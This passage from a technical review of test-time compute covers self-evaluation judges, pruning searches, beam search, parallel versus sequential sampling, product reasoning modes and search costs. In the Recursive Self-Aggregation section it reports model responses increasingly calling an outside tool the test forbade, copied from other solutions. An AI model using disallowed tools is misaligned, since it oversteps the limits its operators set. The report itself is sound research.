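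Buvanesh and colleagues tested SCORPIO with GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B on HMMT, LiveCodeBench and a set of reasoning puzzles, with each model judging its own 128 solutions. The strongest rival was usually V1 (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), which scores solutions in pairs and runs a tournament that matches solutions with similar scores, because close comparisons should be the most informative. SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the strongest rival's on HMMT and the puzzles, and about the same on LiveCodeBench. Random grouping reduced variance faster than the tournament, probably because judgments on close comparisons are less stable. However, the tournament sometimes had lower bias, and groups of eight raised SCORPIO's bias on LiveCodeBench.

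After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of SCORPIO's ranking error, depending on the model and the test. Between rounds 10 and 20, variance fell by 19% to 28%, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. Buvanesh and colleagues extrapolate the variance curve to estimate that bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the error.

That estimate follows largely from the definition of bias. With unlimited rounds, every pair ends up being judged correctly almost always or almost never, unless its two average scores are equal, so nearly all the remaining error must be bias. The more informative result is that bias stops falling while the error is still substantial.

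Ranking error also does not fully predict whether the final choice is right. If a pool has 64 right and 64 wrong solutions and one wrong solution always ranks first, the ranking error can be as low as 1.6%, yet the program returns a wrong answer every time. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking the one sound record out of five to eight than at comparing it with a single flawed one. Some of that drop is expected, because each extra candidate adds another chance for a mistake.

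### Scoring unfinished branches

A search has to judge solutions before they are finished, and Buvanesh and colleagues compared SCORPIO with two other ways of doing this.

DeepConf, from *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses the probabilities the model computes anyway as it writes. Its confidence at one token is

$$C = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_j,$$

where $P_1,\dots,P_k$ are the probabilities of the *k* most likely tokens. The value is high when one token dominates, because the others then have very small probabilities. With *k* = 2, an even choice gives 0.69, and probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give 1.97. The program averages this over a sliding window of about 2,000 tokens. It first writes a few complete chains, typically 16, to set a threshold, then stops any later chain whose confidence drops below it. The completed chains vote, with weights based on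 their confidence.

Selecting chains by the model's own confidence takes no extra model calls, but it can favor wrong answers. Fu and colleagues kept only the tenth of 512 chains in which the model was most confident near the end. Compared with a plain majority vote, this raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on HMMT problems from 69.6% to 83.9%, but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 92.9% to 88.9%.

ThinkPRM, from *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), is a trained scorer that writes out a check of every step before giving its verdict. Khalifa and colleagues first tried reasoning models without further training and found them unreliable. Some solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, and others looped until they ran out of tokens. The team then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 written checks, selected because their verdict on every step matched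 human labels. On a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, ThinkPRM beat a conventional PRM trained on about a hundred times as many labels.

In the search test, the program starts *N* chains and extends each by up to 2,048 tokens. It then scores the unfinished chains and drops the lowest quarter. After four rounds, it runs the remaining chains to completion and chooses a final answer. If none of 128 chains finishes early, 41 remain after the four rounds. SCORPIO is prompted to estimate how likely each unfinished chain is to reach a right answer with its remaining tokens, and every chain gets three scores per round. SCORPIO and ThinkPRM started with 8, 32 or 128 chains. DeepConf, which uses no compute for judging and kept its own stopping rule, started with 16, 64 or 256 so that total compute was comparable.

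On AIME 2024, SCORPIO and DeepConf reached similar peak accuracy with both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B. On LiveCodeBench, SCORPIO's peak was higher than the best alternative's by 10 points with GPT-OSS-20B and 12 points with Qwen3.5-4B. Scoring three times instead of once added 2 to 6 points across three tests.

These gains are large, but they are weak evidence for searching a tree. The procedure never splits a chain into several continuations, so it is only pruning independent samples. Pruning can save tokens, but it can't produce a right solution that the original *N* chains would have missed. SCORPIO's advantage on LiveCodeBench could come largely from the last step, where it compared finished programs while DeepConf picked the one with the highest confidence. ThinkPRM was also at a disadvantage because the version tested had only 1.5 billion parameters, its training data was all mathematics,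 and Buvanesh and colleagues gave it far fewer scoring rounds than its original search used.

### The gap that remains

Even the best self-evaluation left many correct solutions unused. In the tests with 128 finished candidates, SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128 across the six combinations of model and test. When Buvanesh and colleagues ran V1 with GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, the gap grew from about 5 points with 8 candidates to 11 with 128. Accuracy rose slightly, but coverage rose faster.

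More capable models have the same problem. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.1, SCORPIO levelled off about 9 points below pass@8, and further scoring reduced the variance but not the bias. The model compared summaries of its attempts, and those summaries may have left out useful evidence. On the newer Terminal-Bench 4, the difference between pass@1 and pass@5 is 13.0 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. This difference is the selection gap left by choosing at random among five attempts, so it is the most that a perfect judge could add.

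With only a few attempts, the gap between producing a right answer and selecting it can be small. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), one model had a right answer among its attempts on 54 of 60 tasks and selected it on 52. But across 292 pools of attempts from five models, self-evaluation made 185 right choices, only three more than voting. On programming tasks, the models failed to use a right solution in 81 pools, in 64 of them because the model returned no valid choice. A clearer output format might prevent some of these failures even if the models' judgement did not improve.

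A judge should also reject all the candidates when none is correct. *GRACE* (2026), a system for answering questions about data tables, had a correct candidate for 77.6% of questions and chose a correct one for 66.9%, compared with 63.1% for voting. When every candidate was wrong, it rejected them all only 10.2% of the time. In those cases, a search that relied on the judge to decide when to widen would usually have stopped with a wrong answer.

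Some methods combine solutions instead of choosing one. In Recursive Self-Aggregation (RSA), the model reads small random sets of its solutions and writes a new solution from each, then repeats the process with the new solutions. Buvanesh and colleagues ran ten rounds of RSA with GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench. Increasing the pool from 8 solutions to 128 took about 16 times as much compute and lowered final accuracy by 6 points.

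One problem shows how this can happen. In the first round, 5.8% of the 128 responses tried to call an outside tool, which the test doesn't allow. By the last round 40% did, because the model copied the tool calls from the solutions it read. When SCORPIO removed the lower-scoring half of the pool after every round, these responses almost disappeared, and accuracy on the problem rose from 40% to 87%. Over the whole test, larger pools then helped instead of hurting. The tool calls explain only part of the original decline. Singh and colleagues had already found a more general cause in their runs of RSA, where pass@N fell with each round, which means that the rewriting lost correct solutions.

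### What might reduce the bias?

Repetition can't remove a judge's bias, so another option is to use a different judge. Buvanesh and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment with solutions by Qwen3.5-4B. On HMMT, replacing Qwen's own verdicts with GPT-OSS-20B's cut the ranking error from 0.17 to 0.07 and raised accuracy from 67.6% to 75.0%. On LiveCodeBench, the error fell from 0.23 to 0.13 and accuracy rose from 57.0% to 71.6%.

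However, GPT-OSS-20B is also a more capable model, and anyone who can run it could have it write the solutions too. Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the generator's own family, also reduced the bias, so at least some of the benefit comes from ability. The comparison with Gemma-4-E4B is more informative about the effect of using a judge from a different family. On LiveCodeBench, its bias was about the same as Qwen3.5-4B's, but the two judges disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, and each was right on roughly half of those. Combining such judges might therefore correct some mistakes, though Iyengar's panel of judges, described in the previous section, improved selection on GPQA but hardly at all on MATH-500.

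The broadest evidence comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which covers 37 models and nine tests. Lu and colleagues measure a judge's usefulness by its gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model is right half the time and 70% of the answers a judge accepts are right, the gain is 20 points. Gains were smallest when models judged themselves and largest when the judge came from another model family. The more a judge's own solutions resembled the ones it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted.

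Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own solutions. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because these models already check their work while solving the problem. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but only 1–2% of Llama 3's.

This is good evidence that self-evaluation is a poor choice for such models, but weaker evidence that a judge's difference from the solver matters more than its ability. A strong model judging other families mostly checks weaker models' solutions, which contain more errors and perhaps more obvious ones. A cleaner test would compare judges of equal ability on the same solutions.

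Another approach is to give the judge new evidence. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of having the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, choose among five attempts at each Terminal-Bench 2.1 task. In the first, the model read and compared the records of the attempts. In the second, it wrote acceptance criteria from the task description without seeing the attempt, then ran checks on the files and programs the attempt had produced. On the 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, the model chose a successful one 24 times by reading and 30 times by running checks. Over all 89 tasks, the selection gap was 13.5 points with reading and 6.7 with checks.

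The scoring rule may overstate the second method's success, because ranking by check results allows ties, and a task counted as solved if any of the top-ranked attempts succeeded. Even so, the result agrees with the much older SQL experiment, in which running the queries improved CodeLlama's pairwise accuracy by 25 points. Neither result applies to tasks where there is nothing to run. Lu and colleagues found that judging helped least on factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it.

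## Does search still help models trained to reason at length?

Reasoning models may gain as little from search as from judging their own solutions, because they already do some searching while they write. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, usually by rewarding right final answers, and the models learn to write long chains in which they start on one approach, write something like "wait", and go back to try another. A single chain therefore contains part of the tree that a separate search program would have built, and the model itself proposes the alternatives, judges them and decides when to give up on one.

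An outer search then has fewer errors to correct. Tree of Thoughts did so well on the Game of 24 partly because GPT-4's chains couldn't recover from a bad first move. A chain that can recover has a lower error rate, and the problems it still gets wrong are those where backtracking failed too. Forest-of-Thought with four trees, for instance, solved only one more AIME problem than a single pass of QwQ-32B-preview.

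### When does backtracking inside a chain help?

Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, describe backtracking with a small model. A language model can attack a problem by any of *m* approaches. It starts with approach *i* with probability $\pi_i$, and an attempt by that approach succeeds with probability $\theta_i$. After a failure it switches to another approach, picked at random, with probability ρ, and otherwise tries the same one again. With two attempts, switching changes the chance of success by

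$$\rho\sum_{i=1}^{m}\pi_i(1-\theta_i)\big(\bar\theta_{-i}-\theta_i\big),$$

where $\bar\theta_{-i}$ is the average success rate of the other approaches. The factor $\pi_i(1-\theta_i)$ is the chance that the model began with approach *i* and failed, and the last bracket is what it gains by leaving. Backtracking therefore pays when a failure is evidence that the model had picked a poor approach.

The table below uses invented success rates of 20% for a weak approach and 50% for a strong one. It also shows two independent chains, counted as a success if either is right.

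| Two attempts | Model starts with the weak approach 70% of the time | Model starts with the weak approach 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Same approach twice | 48% | 63% |
| Switch after a failure | 60% | 60% |
| Two independent chains | 50% | 65% |

Choraria and colleagues calculate that a chain that switches approaches does better than two fresh chains when the model's first instinct is usually bad, and worse when it is usually good. The calculation assumes that the model notices each failure, which is the hard part on difficult problems. They didn't test it on real chains, because the word "wait" can mark either a change of approach or hesitation.

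### Wider beams of probable text

The broadest test of beam search on reasoning models had discouraging results. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated over thirty billion tokens with eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters, six of them reasoning models. They tested the models on AIME 2024, both 2025 AIME exams, and GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of the GPQA science questions.

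Widening the beam left accuracy flat or lowered it. Accuracy dropped sharply beyond a width of 2 for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and flattened or declined for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. The models without reasoning training also got worse. Agarwal and colleagues list beam results at a width of 8 for seven models on four tests. The beam beat a majority vote over eight chains in two of those 28 comparisons, tied in two and lost in 24.

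These are the error rates on the 60 AIME problems, pooled from the results for the separate exams:

| Model | Beam search, width 8 | Majority vote, 8 chains | Vote among the shortest chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 18% | 23% |
| QwQ-32B | 32% | 18% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22% | 15% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42% | 30% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 70% | 35% | 35% |
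| DeepSeek-Chat (no reasoning training) | 75% | 62% | 75% |

One problem is worth 1.7 points here, so the gaps for individual models in the reasoning group are only four to eight problems. But the gaps are all in the same direction, and the beam had no compute advantage. With QwQ-32B, the beam used 107,000 tokens per problem and the vote used 106,000. The two methods were closer on GPQA Diamond, where the beam ranged from 1.5 points ahead to 5 points behind.

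This beam search kept the partial texts to which the model assigned the highest probability, without using a PRM or other judge of correctness, so the result is not evidence against tree search in general. On hard problems, the right continuation is often not the most probable one. Dalal and colleagues likewise found that wider beams helped with PRM scoring but not with perplexity scoring.

Token-level beam search probably also produces too little variety. Partial texts that differ by only a few words can all survive, so a beam of eight may hold eight wordings of one chain, whereas the vote had eight separate chains. Studies of searches that steer reasoning models with a trained scorer, such as the value-guided beam search mentioned earlier, have reported gains over sampling, and Agarwal and colleagues' experiment has no bearing on those results.

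### Are the shortest chains the best ones?

The last column of the table shows a kind of vote that uses less compute. The program starts *N* chains at once, stops as soon as *k* of them have finished, and takes the majority answer among those *k*. The idea is that a model that reasons for a long time has often gone wrong.

For some models, shorter reasoning chains are more often correct. Among problems with both short and long chains, DeepSeek-R1's short chains were right 95% of the time on easy problems and its long ones 72%. On hard problems, the figures were 61% and 48%. Qwen3-32B showed the opposite pattern on hard problems, with 22% for short chains and 45% for long ones. Agarwal and colleagues call R1 a short-horizon model and Qwen3-32B a long-horizon one, and suspect that the difference comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm. They also classify GPT-OSS-120B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B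 as long-horizon, although long chains were ahead by only 5 points and 1 point, respectively, on hard problems.

The difference matters to anyone who stops chains early. Voting among the shortest chains quadrupled Qwen3-32B's error rate on AIME, while it raised the other reasoning models' error rates by three to seven points.

The token savings also seem overstated. For QwQ-32B, Agarwal and colleagues list 10,400 tokens for this method and about ten times as many for the full vote. But the finished chains took 9,600 tokens each, and eight chains of that length would total about 77,000. The 10,400 figure appears to leave out the chains that the program abandoned. If so, the method saves perhaps a quarter of the tokens with this model, though it still returns an answer in about half the time.

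Their final recipe contains no tree search. With plenty of compute, they recommend a majority vote over as many chains as possible, for every kind of model and every difficulty level. With little compute, they recommend using the answer from the first chain to finish for short-horizon models and running one ordinary chain for long-horizon models. The high-compute recommendation is well supported among the methods tested, but the low-compute one depends on the questionable token counts.

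### How varied are the model's attempts?

Choraria and colleagues propose a way to predict which models will gain from breadth and which from depth, meaning further work on a few promising starts. They argue that the better choice depends on how many different approaches a model tries when asked the same question repeatedly.

Their measure is the Vendi score. For *n* responses to one question, the program builds a table *K* of the similarity between every pair, computes the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ of *K*/*n*, and takes

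$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

The score is 1 if all responses are identical and *n* if they have nothing in common. Two responses with a similarity of 0.9 give eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05 and a score of 1.22, so they count as little more than one response.

Their theory treats search as a budget of *N* attempts, of which a share α goes to finding the best approach and the rest to repeating it. If one attempt by the best approach succeeds with probability $\theta^*$ and an ordinary attempt with probability $\bar\theta$, concentrating on the best approach beats plain sampling when

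$$\alpha \le 1-\frac{\log(1-\bar\theta)}{\log(1-\theta^*)}.$$

Suppose *N* = 16, $\theta^*$ = 0.4 and $\bar\theta$ = 0.2. The formula then allows nine exploratory attempts. If the model tries the best approach 30% of the time, nine attempts are just enough to find it with 95% probability. If the model tries it only 10% of the time, as a model with many different ideas might, reaching 95% takes 29 attempts, which is more than the whole budget. The formula leaves out the chance that an exploratory attempt solves the problem, which understates the value of exploring. It also assumes that the program recognises the best approach on sight, which overstates that value. It is therefore more useful for understanding the trade-off than for setting α.

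The experiment used 1,024 of the hardest problems in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset, and eight versions of three models. A base model has had only its initial training on text, an instruct model has also been tuned to follow requests, and an RLVR model has had further reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. In plain sampling, the model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. The two alternatives started with 32 short openings, kept the six most varied, and used the remaining attempts to improve on failures. One branched again at tokens where the model had been uncertain, and the other had the model criticise a failed attempt and write a new one. The table gives 1 − pass@16, the share of problems with no right answer among the 16 attempts.

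| Model | Plain sampling | Branching at uncertain tokens | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B base | 10.0% | 36.2% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-4B instruct | 8.8% | 8.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-4B RLVR | 31.2% | 25.3% | 26.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B base | 14.9% | 9.3% | 11.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B instruct | 32.0% | 18.5% | 19.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B RLVR | 28.0% | 17.0% | 21.9% |
| Nemotron-3-30B base | 7.2% | 22.7% | 16.8% |
| Nemotron-3-30B instruct | 50.1% | 35.6% | 30.6% |

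All five tuned models gained from depth, while two of the three base models did much worse with it. The Vendi scores roughly fit this pattern, since every base model wrote more varied responses than its instruct version. Choraria and colleagues conclude that a varied model should use its budget for breadth, and that a model whose attempts are all alike loses little by refining a few of them.

The prediction is less reliable than that conclusion suggests. OLMo's base model gained from both methods, and Qwen's base model lost the most even though Qwen had the smallest difference in variety between its base and instruct versions. The gains also went mostly to models with high failure rates, which had more room to improve whatever the cause. Nemotron's instruct model often ran out of tokens before finishing, and Choraria and colleagues attribute both its poor baseline and its large improvement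 to that. Changing the prompt also altered the results substantially.

The tests also gave the methods advantages that a user wouldn't have. The methods refined an attempt only if it was wrong, which requires an answer key, and pass@16 doesn't require choosing one answer from the 16 attempts. More varied attempts can make that choice harder. Among the base models, wrong responses were more varied than right ones, so some of the measured diversity came from mistakes.

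### Separate attempts or successive ones?

A reasoning model can solve a problem several times from scratch, or it can read its previous solution and try to improve on it. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, using Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For the same number of solutions, separate attempts beat successive ones on AIME 2025 and on 167 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, although successive attempts should in principle be stronger because the model has more to go on. Asking a model to find and fix its mistakes worked less well on AIME than writing "Please re-answer."

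Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for why separate attempts beat successive ones. One was that a vote or a scorer chooses among separate attempts, while a successive run returns only its last answer. They applied the same selection to both, which narrowed the gap in some cases but did not close it. When they picked answers with a perfect check, the gap persisted and sometimes grew, which means the successive solutions included a right one less often.

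Another possible explanation was the longer input, since the model has to read its earlier work, but length alone did no harm in a test that put irrelevant program files in front of each programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of problems per attempt with no extra text and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of it. With the best of eight attempts, it solved 77.8% in both conditions.

The remaining explanation was a lack of exploration. Models given an earlier solution reasoned more briefly and tended to repeat it. By the eighth round, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged under 2,000 thinking tokens when given all its previous solutions. On one AIME problem whose answer is 735, Qwen3-14B answered 147 in consecutive solutions, based on the same false claim about cubes. Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs were more alike when written in succession, with an average similarity of 0.96 according to one text-similarity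 model, compared with 0.88 when written separately. Gu and colleagues also found attention patterns in Qwen3-14B that link each new solution to matching passages in the old ones, whether or not those were right. This is consistent with copying, but they did not disable the patterns to test whether exploration returned.

Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash read earlier solutions improved a single attempt but made a pool of several attempts worse, because attempts that had read the same solutions added little to one another.

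Comparing methods by the number of solutions instead of tokens favours separate attempts here, because successive attempts involved much less thinking. Some of the gap may come from this difference in compute, but a user can't easily close it by raising the budget, because the models stopped early even with no limit on their thinking.

Better feedback did help. When Gu and colleagues showed the models the errors from every test, including the hidden tests used for grading, successive attempts caught up for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter R1 model, but not for the 7-billion one. This may reconcile Gu and colleagues' results with the gains from self-critique in Choraria and colleagues' table, where each revision followed an attempt already known to be wrong, the model saw at most one earlier attempt, and the search had begun from six different openings. Copying may also help explain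 why AB-MCTS did poorly when its only feedback was a score.

### Training the tree into the model

If reasoning models already search within a chain, training might improve that search. *ToTRL* (2025) tried this by training Qwen3-8B on 1,440 puzzles, half of them small Sudokus and half alphametics, in which each letter of a sum stands for a digit. A prompt asks the model to write out a tree of thoughts itself, with no outside program to manage the branches. The reward is 1 if the output has the right format and lists every solution and no others, and −1 otherwise, so the model can't earn the 1 by stopping at the first solution it finds.

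Training has two stages. For the first 1,080 puzzles the model's usual long reasoning is off, because the habit of working in a line is hard to break. The remaining 360 puzzles turn it back on. Most of the tests then used puzzles of other kinds:

| Test | Qwen3-8B, ordinary prompt | Qwen3-8B, tree prompt | After training, ordinary prompt | After training, tree prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 crosswords | 37.8% | 37.6% | 35.0% | 50.8% |
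| 9×9 Sudoku | 18.0% | 8.0% | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| Knights and knaves | 95.0% | 70.0% | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| Poker 24 game | 46.8% | 48.5% | 51.9% | 60.3% |
| Make 24 | 61.4% | 60.0% | 64.8% | 66.1% |

Before training, telling the reasoning model to think in a tree either didn't help or lowered scores on most of these puzzles. After training, the same instruction improved all five scores. The trained model also did better than the original at a range of thinking-token limits, so its improvement didn't come only from writing more.

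The experiment lacks a model trained on the same puzzles with an ordinary prompt, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from learning to branch and how much from practice at puzzles. The crossword result is the best evidence of learning to branch, because the gain appears only with the tree prompt. The mathematics results are weaker evidence, because the rise in AIME 2025 accuracy from 53.3% to 63.3% amounts to three problems, and *ToTRL* used the ordinary prompt for mathematics.

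### Parallel reasoning as a product

Several companies now sell modes that do more work on each question than their ordinary reasoning models. Google has disclosed the most about how this works. Its Deep Think mode uses "parallel thinking", which lets the model explore and combine several solutions at once (Google DeepMind, 2025). The model can also revise or merge ideas before it settles on an answer, according to a Google description quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

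Deep Think's scores are high, but they don't isolate the effect of parallel thinking. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* page lists 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, against 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering* gives 48.4% for Deep Think and 37.5% for the ordinary model. The version numbers suggest that the underlying models may differ. According to Neowin, an earlier Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2 with code execution, and 41% on Humanity's Last Exam. Both versions of Deep Think reasoned in parallel, so something else must account for much of the rise from 45.1% to 84.6%.

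These figures have an advantage over the pass@N results in many research papers because their error rates already include any selection gap. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* document for Deep Think states that Gemini's scores are pass@1 unless it specifies otherwise, so the mode has to pick its own answer. The selection gap can be large for current models, as the Terminal-Bench figures in the previous section show.

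OpenAI explains how it bills for pro mode more clearly than how the mode works. Its guide to reasoning models lists the mode for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, separately from the setting for how long a model reasons. According to OpenAI, pro mode "performs more model work" and "aggregates" that work, and OpenAI charges for the tokens at the model's standard rates. "Aggregates" may mean that the system combines several lines of reasoning, or only that it totals the bill. The guide gives no number of lines and no rule for choosing among them.

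| Mode | What the company discloses about the method | Price against the ordinary mode |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think | Explores several ideas at once, then revises or combines them | Sold by subscription and early-access programme, so no simple ratio |
| OpenAI pro mode | More model work per request | Same price per token, more tokens |
| Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent | Several agents work in parallel | Same price per token, more agents using them |

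OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists standard rates of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, describes pro mode on its *GPT-6 Astra Pro* page as the same underlying model and says a typical request costs "several times" as much as in ordinary mode. The output for a 20,000-token answer costs $1 in ordinary mode, so the same question might cost several dollars in pro mode.

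The premium was explicit in older prices. In December 2025, TestingCatalog reported $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 and $168 for GPT-5.2 Pro, a ratio of 12, which also held for input tokens. That ratio doesn't establish that Pro ran about a dozen chains, because the price also covers margins, longer chains and any final step that combines them. The name "Pro" can mislead too. In ChatGPT, OpenAI uses "GPT-6 Pro" for GPT-6 Astra, which costs five times as much per token as GPT-6 Sol because it is a different model.

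xAI is open about using several agents. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent Beta* page describes agents that collaborate in parallel on research tasks, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. The price-comparison site Token Plan lists the same rates for ordinary Grok 4.20. For the older Grok 4 Heavy, LLM Stats' *Grok-4 Heavy* page gives about ten times the compute of Grok 4, with agents that compare their solutions instead of voting. That figure comes from an outside site and not from xAI's own page. OpenAI has a similar feature in testing, in which a GPT-5.6 model hands parts of a task to parallel subagents and combines their results. OpenAI recommends it for tasks that divide cleanly into independent parts, which is a different use of breadth from trying the same problem several times.

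None of these descriptions mentions scoring partial solutions and pruning the weak ones, the defining steps of tree search. They sound more like sampling whole lines of reasoning and then merging them, an approach that Agarwal and colleagues' and Gu and colleagues' results would also support. This is an inference from short product descriptions, and a company could run a tree search inside any of these modes without mentioning it.

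## What does a wider search cost, and when does it repay that cost?

Companies that sell parallel reasoning include the cost of the search in the price of an answer. Anyone who runs a search directly pays for the tokens the model reads and the tokens it writes. The written tokens are often the smaller part of the bill, because each request repeats the problem and all the earlier steps, and the scorer has to read every candidate.

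Suppose a problem takes 1,000 tokens to state, including worked examples, and a solution takes ten steps of 100 tokens each. A beam search keeps four partial solutions and samples four continuations of each, with one request per partial solution. The table shows the cost at the GPT-6 Astra rates given earlier, $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. It assumes that the same model scores the steps and that the scores are short enough to add little to the cost.

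| Item | Single chain | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 1,000 | 14,800 |
| Tokens read to write steps | 1,000 | 55,000 |
| Tokens read to score steps | 0 | 234,800 |
| Price | $0.06 | $3.64 |

The search generates about 15 times as much text as the chain but costs 60 times as much. Fifteen independent chains would cost at most $0.90. Input also accounts for most of the cost in real runs. In *Chain-in-Tree*, Li (2025) ran a Monte Carlo tree search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ten block-stacking tasks for $8.86. The search used nearly two million input tokens, which made up about two-thirds of the bill at $3 per million.

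A server can avoid most of the rereading by keeping its processed form of a shared beginning in a key-value cache in memory. In the example, the scorer would then process 15,800 new tokens instead of 234,800. How much this lowers a customer's bill depends on what the provider charges for cached tokens.

The key-value cache for Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 131 kilobytes of memory per token at 16-bit precision. If 64 branches share 2,000 tokens and each add 500 of their own, storing every branch separately takes 21 gigabytes. Storing the shared tokens only once reduces the total to 4.5 gigabytes.

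### Total tokens and sequential tokens

Waiting time depends on how many tokens the model has to write one after another. Sixty-four chains written in parallel take about as long as the slowest one, if the hardware can run all 64 at once. Rollouts in Monte Carlo tree search, however, normally have to run one after another.

A method can therefore look efficient by one measure and inefficient by the other. *LLMs Improving LLMs* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several voting methods using Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024. One generated all 64 chains, another generated them in groups of eight until the answers were stable, and a third generated them one at a time until confidence in the leading answer was high enough. The last two columns are estimates based on an average chain length of 13,900 tokens and a speed of 50 tokens per second.

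| Voting method | Accuracy | Total tokens | Sequential tokens | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 chains at once | 80.0% | 887,000 | 14,000 | 5 minutes |
| Groups of eight | 80.0% | 529,000 | 66,000 | 22 minutes |
| One at a time | 80.1% | 176,000 | 176,000 | 59 minutes |

Accuracy is the same throughout, and the ranking by total tokens is the reverse of the ranking by waiting time. The time estimates are too low for the parallel methods, which have to wait for the slowest chain in each group. Even if the slowest of the 64 chains were three times the average length, though, the full vote would take only 14 minutes.

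On a busy server, total tokens also affect the wait, because requests queue for the same hardware. Kim, Lee and colleagues (*Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, 2026) sent a stream of mathematics problems to a machine with four H100 GPUs and measured p99 latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish. Beam search with eight beams had the worst p99 latency, although it can extend all its beams at once. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search ran its rollouts in sequence, but it improved on beam search's p99 latency by a factor of 1.64 on average because it generated fewer tokens. A parallel method suits one urgent question on an idle machine, but it can be slower when many people share the machine.

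### A common way to report compute

Published comparisons often leave out some of these costs. Wei and colleagues propose that every study report four quantities: the compute for generating, the compute for scoring, the compute for outside checks such as running code, and the elapsed time. They estimate the total compute for a problem as

$$C \approx 2\,(N_g T_g + N_s T_s) + K,$$

where $N_g$ and $N_s$ are the numbers of parameters in the generator and the scorer, $T_g$ and $T_s$ are their numbers of tokens, and *K* is the compute for outside checks. The factor of 2 reflects the multiplication and addition that each parameter contributes per token.

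The token counts need to include tokens read as well as tokens written, because otherwise a scorer that reads a long solution and returns one number appears to use almost no compute. For the beam search above, with an 8-billion-parameter generator and a 7-billion-parameter scorer, the formula gives 4.4 × 10¹⁵ operations without a cache, three-quarters of them for scoring. With a cache, it gives 4.7 × 10¹⁴, just under half of them for scoring. Wei and colleagues read the literature as showing that spending roughly 20–30% of inference compute on evaluation gives robust gains, and that search gains little for the compute it uses when most of that compute goes to evaluation.

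They also encourage authors to plot accuracy against compute and to report tokens per solved problem. The plot is more useful for deciding how wide to search, because it shows how much extra compute each additional solution takes, while tokens per solved problem is an average over all of them. In Li's tests of Qwen3-32B on 100 MATH-500 problems, a single chain solved 79 in 1.6 hours and a Tree of Thoughts beam search solved 87 in 21 hours. The search averaged about a quarter of an hour per solved problem, but it took 19.4 hours longer than the single chain to solve eight more problems, or about 2.4 hours for each additional one.

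### The break-even rule

The cost of each additional right answer is what matters for deciding when to stop. Let *V* be the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one, *E*(*b*) the error rate at breadth *b*, and *C*(*b*) the full cost per question. Widening the search from *b* to *b*′ pays when

$$V\,\big[E(b)-E(b')\big] > C(b')-C(b).$$

The best breadth *b* minimizes *C*(*b*) + *V* × *E*(*b*), the cost of the search plus the expected loss from wrong answers.

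The MATH-500 error rates for Forest-of-Thought can serve as an example, with invented prices of a tenth of a cent for a single model pass and one cent for each tree, including scoring.

| Computation | Error rate | Cost | Total if *V* = $0.50 | Total if *V* = $5 | Total if *V* = $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 17.4% | $0.001 | **$0.088** | $0.87 | $17.40 |
| 2 trees | 17.0% | $0.02 | $0.105 | $0.87 | $17.02 |
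| 4 trees | 14.2% | $0.04 | $0.111 | **$0.75** | $14.24 |
| 8 trees | 13.8% | $0.08 | $0.149 | $0.77 | **$13.88** |

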